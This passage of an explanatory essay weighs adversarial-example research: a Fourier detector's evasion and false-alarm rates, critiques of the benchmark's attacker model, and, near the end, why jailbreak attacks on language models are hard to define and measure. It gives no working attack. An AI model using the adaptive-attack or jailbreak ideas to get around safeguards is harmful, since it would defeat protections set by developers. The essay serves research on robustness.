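The strongest form of the argument is that a filter that needs little compute would stop nearly every attack counted as a success on the leaderboard, so researchers are giving up clean accuracy to solve a problem that has an easier solution. On ImageNet, the detector also missed fewer AutoAttack and PGD images when the photographs were larger, so results on small images may not hold for larger ones. A larger image altered within the same radius probably gives the detector more evidence, since the attack leaves traces in more pixels.

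The size of the change to the image explains much of the difference between attacks. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack look for the smallest change that fools the network, while AutoAttack and PGD may use the whole allowed radius. An attacker doesn't need a radius of 8/255 to fool an undefended network, since AutoAttack fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 94% of images at 2/255. About 10% of all attempts at that radius both fooled the network and escaped detection.

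The detector also raises false alarms. If the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the published figures imply that it flagged about 8% of clean CIFAR-10 images and a third of clean ImageNet images 128 pixels wide. On the same assumption, a second version, which uses the network's internal features, would have flagged only about 3% of those ImageNet images while catching almost every AutoAttack image.

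The main weakness is that none of these attacks tried to avoid the detector, although the benchmark assumes an attacker who knows the whole defence. An adaptive attack could include the detector's output in its loss and search for a change that fools both the classifier and the detector. The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that earlier detectors of adversarial images eventually failed against newer attacks. The Fourier detector might do better, but it would have to be tested against adaptive attacks to show that.

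### Does the benchmark's attacker exist?

In the best-known critique of the benchmark's premise, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that most papers on defences studied an abstract game unrelated to any specific security problem. A real attacker rarely has to start from one particular image and keep every change too small to notice. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop or recolour it, as long as people can still see what it shows, or choose another picture.

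Such an attacker can also look for unaltered images that the network misclassifies. A defence that lowers clean accuracy from 82% to 74% gives the attacker more of these images to choose from. By this reasoning, a network can move up the leaderboard while becoming easier to exploit in practice.

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues gave reasons to study adversarial examples even where no such attacker exists. An attack searches for a network's worst failures, which random tests can miss but which could occur by chance in a system that runs for long enough. Adversarial examples also reveal a difference between networks and people that clean accuracy doesn't measure. If a change that a person can't see makes a network label a cat as a truck, the network isn't recognising cats as people do, however well it scores on ordinary photographs. These arguments are compatible with those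 of Gilmer's group, which objected mainly to unsupported claims about security, and Goodfellow was an author of both papers.

An attacker who may make any change that leaves the object recognisable can make small changes too, so a network must resist small changes to be secure against that attacker. This resistance isn't sufficient for security, though. Gilmer's argument still applies, because blocking one method does little good if the attacker has easier ones.

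Another defence of the benchmark, from Rando and colleagues, is that it made failure easy to recognise. They call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem and say it remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. But researchers could agree on what the attacker may do, search for attacks automatically and count the misclassified images. That agreement let outsiders prove published defences had failed.

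Newer work on large language models often lacks these advantages. In a jailbreak, someone writes a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers tried to prevent. "Harmful" content has no formal definition, and the prompt has no equivalent of ε to limit it. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attack can't follow a gradient in small steps as it can with pixels. People still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that model makes mistakes. Companies may change a model without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

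Rando and colleagues also describe the opposing view that research on language models looks less successful because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that showing an attack on a deployed system is useful even when nobody can define harm precisely. But they recommend narrow problems with clear rules for scientific understanding, because researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving broader ones.

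The value of solving such a narrow problem depends on how well the solution works on other problems. The evidence from images is mixed, since ℓ∞ training more than doubled ConvNeXt's average accuracy under Kaufmann's attacks, but only to 22.3%. Rando and colleagues suggest that papers should state whether they aim to secure a real system or to advance understanding. A paper on CIFAR-10 can advance understanding without a realistic attacker. A company protecting an image filter would need to know what its own attackers can change and how many more ordinary images the defended filter would misclassify.
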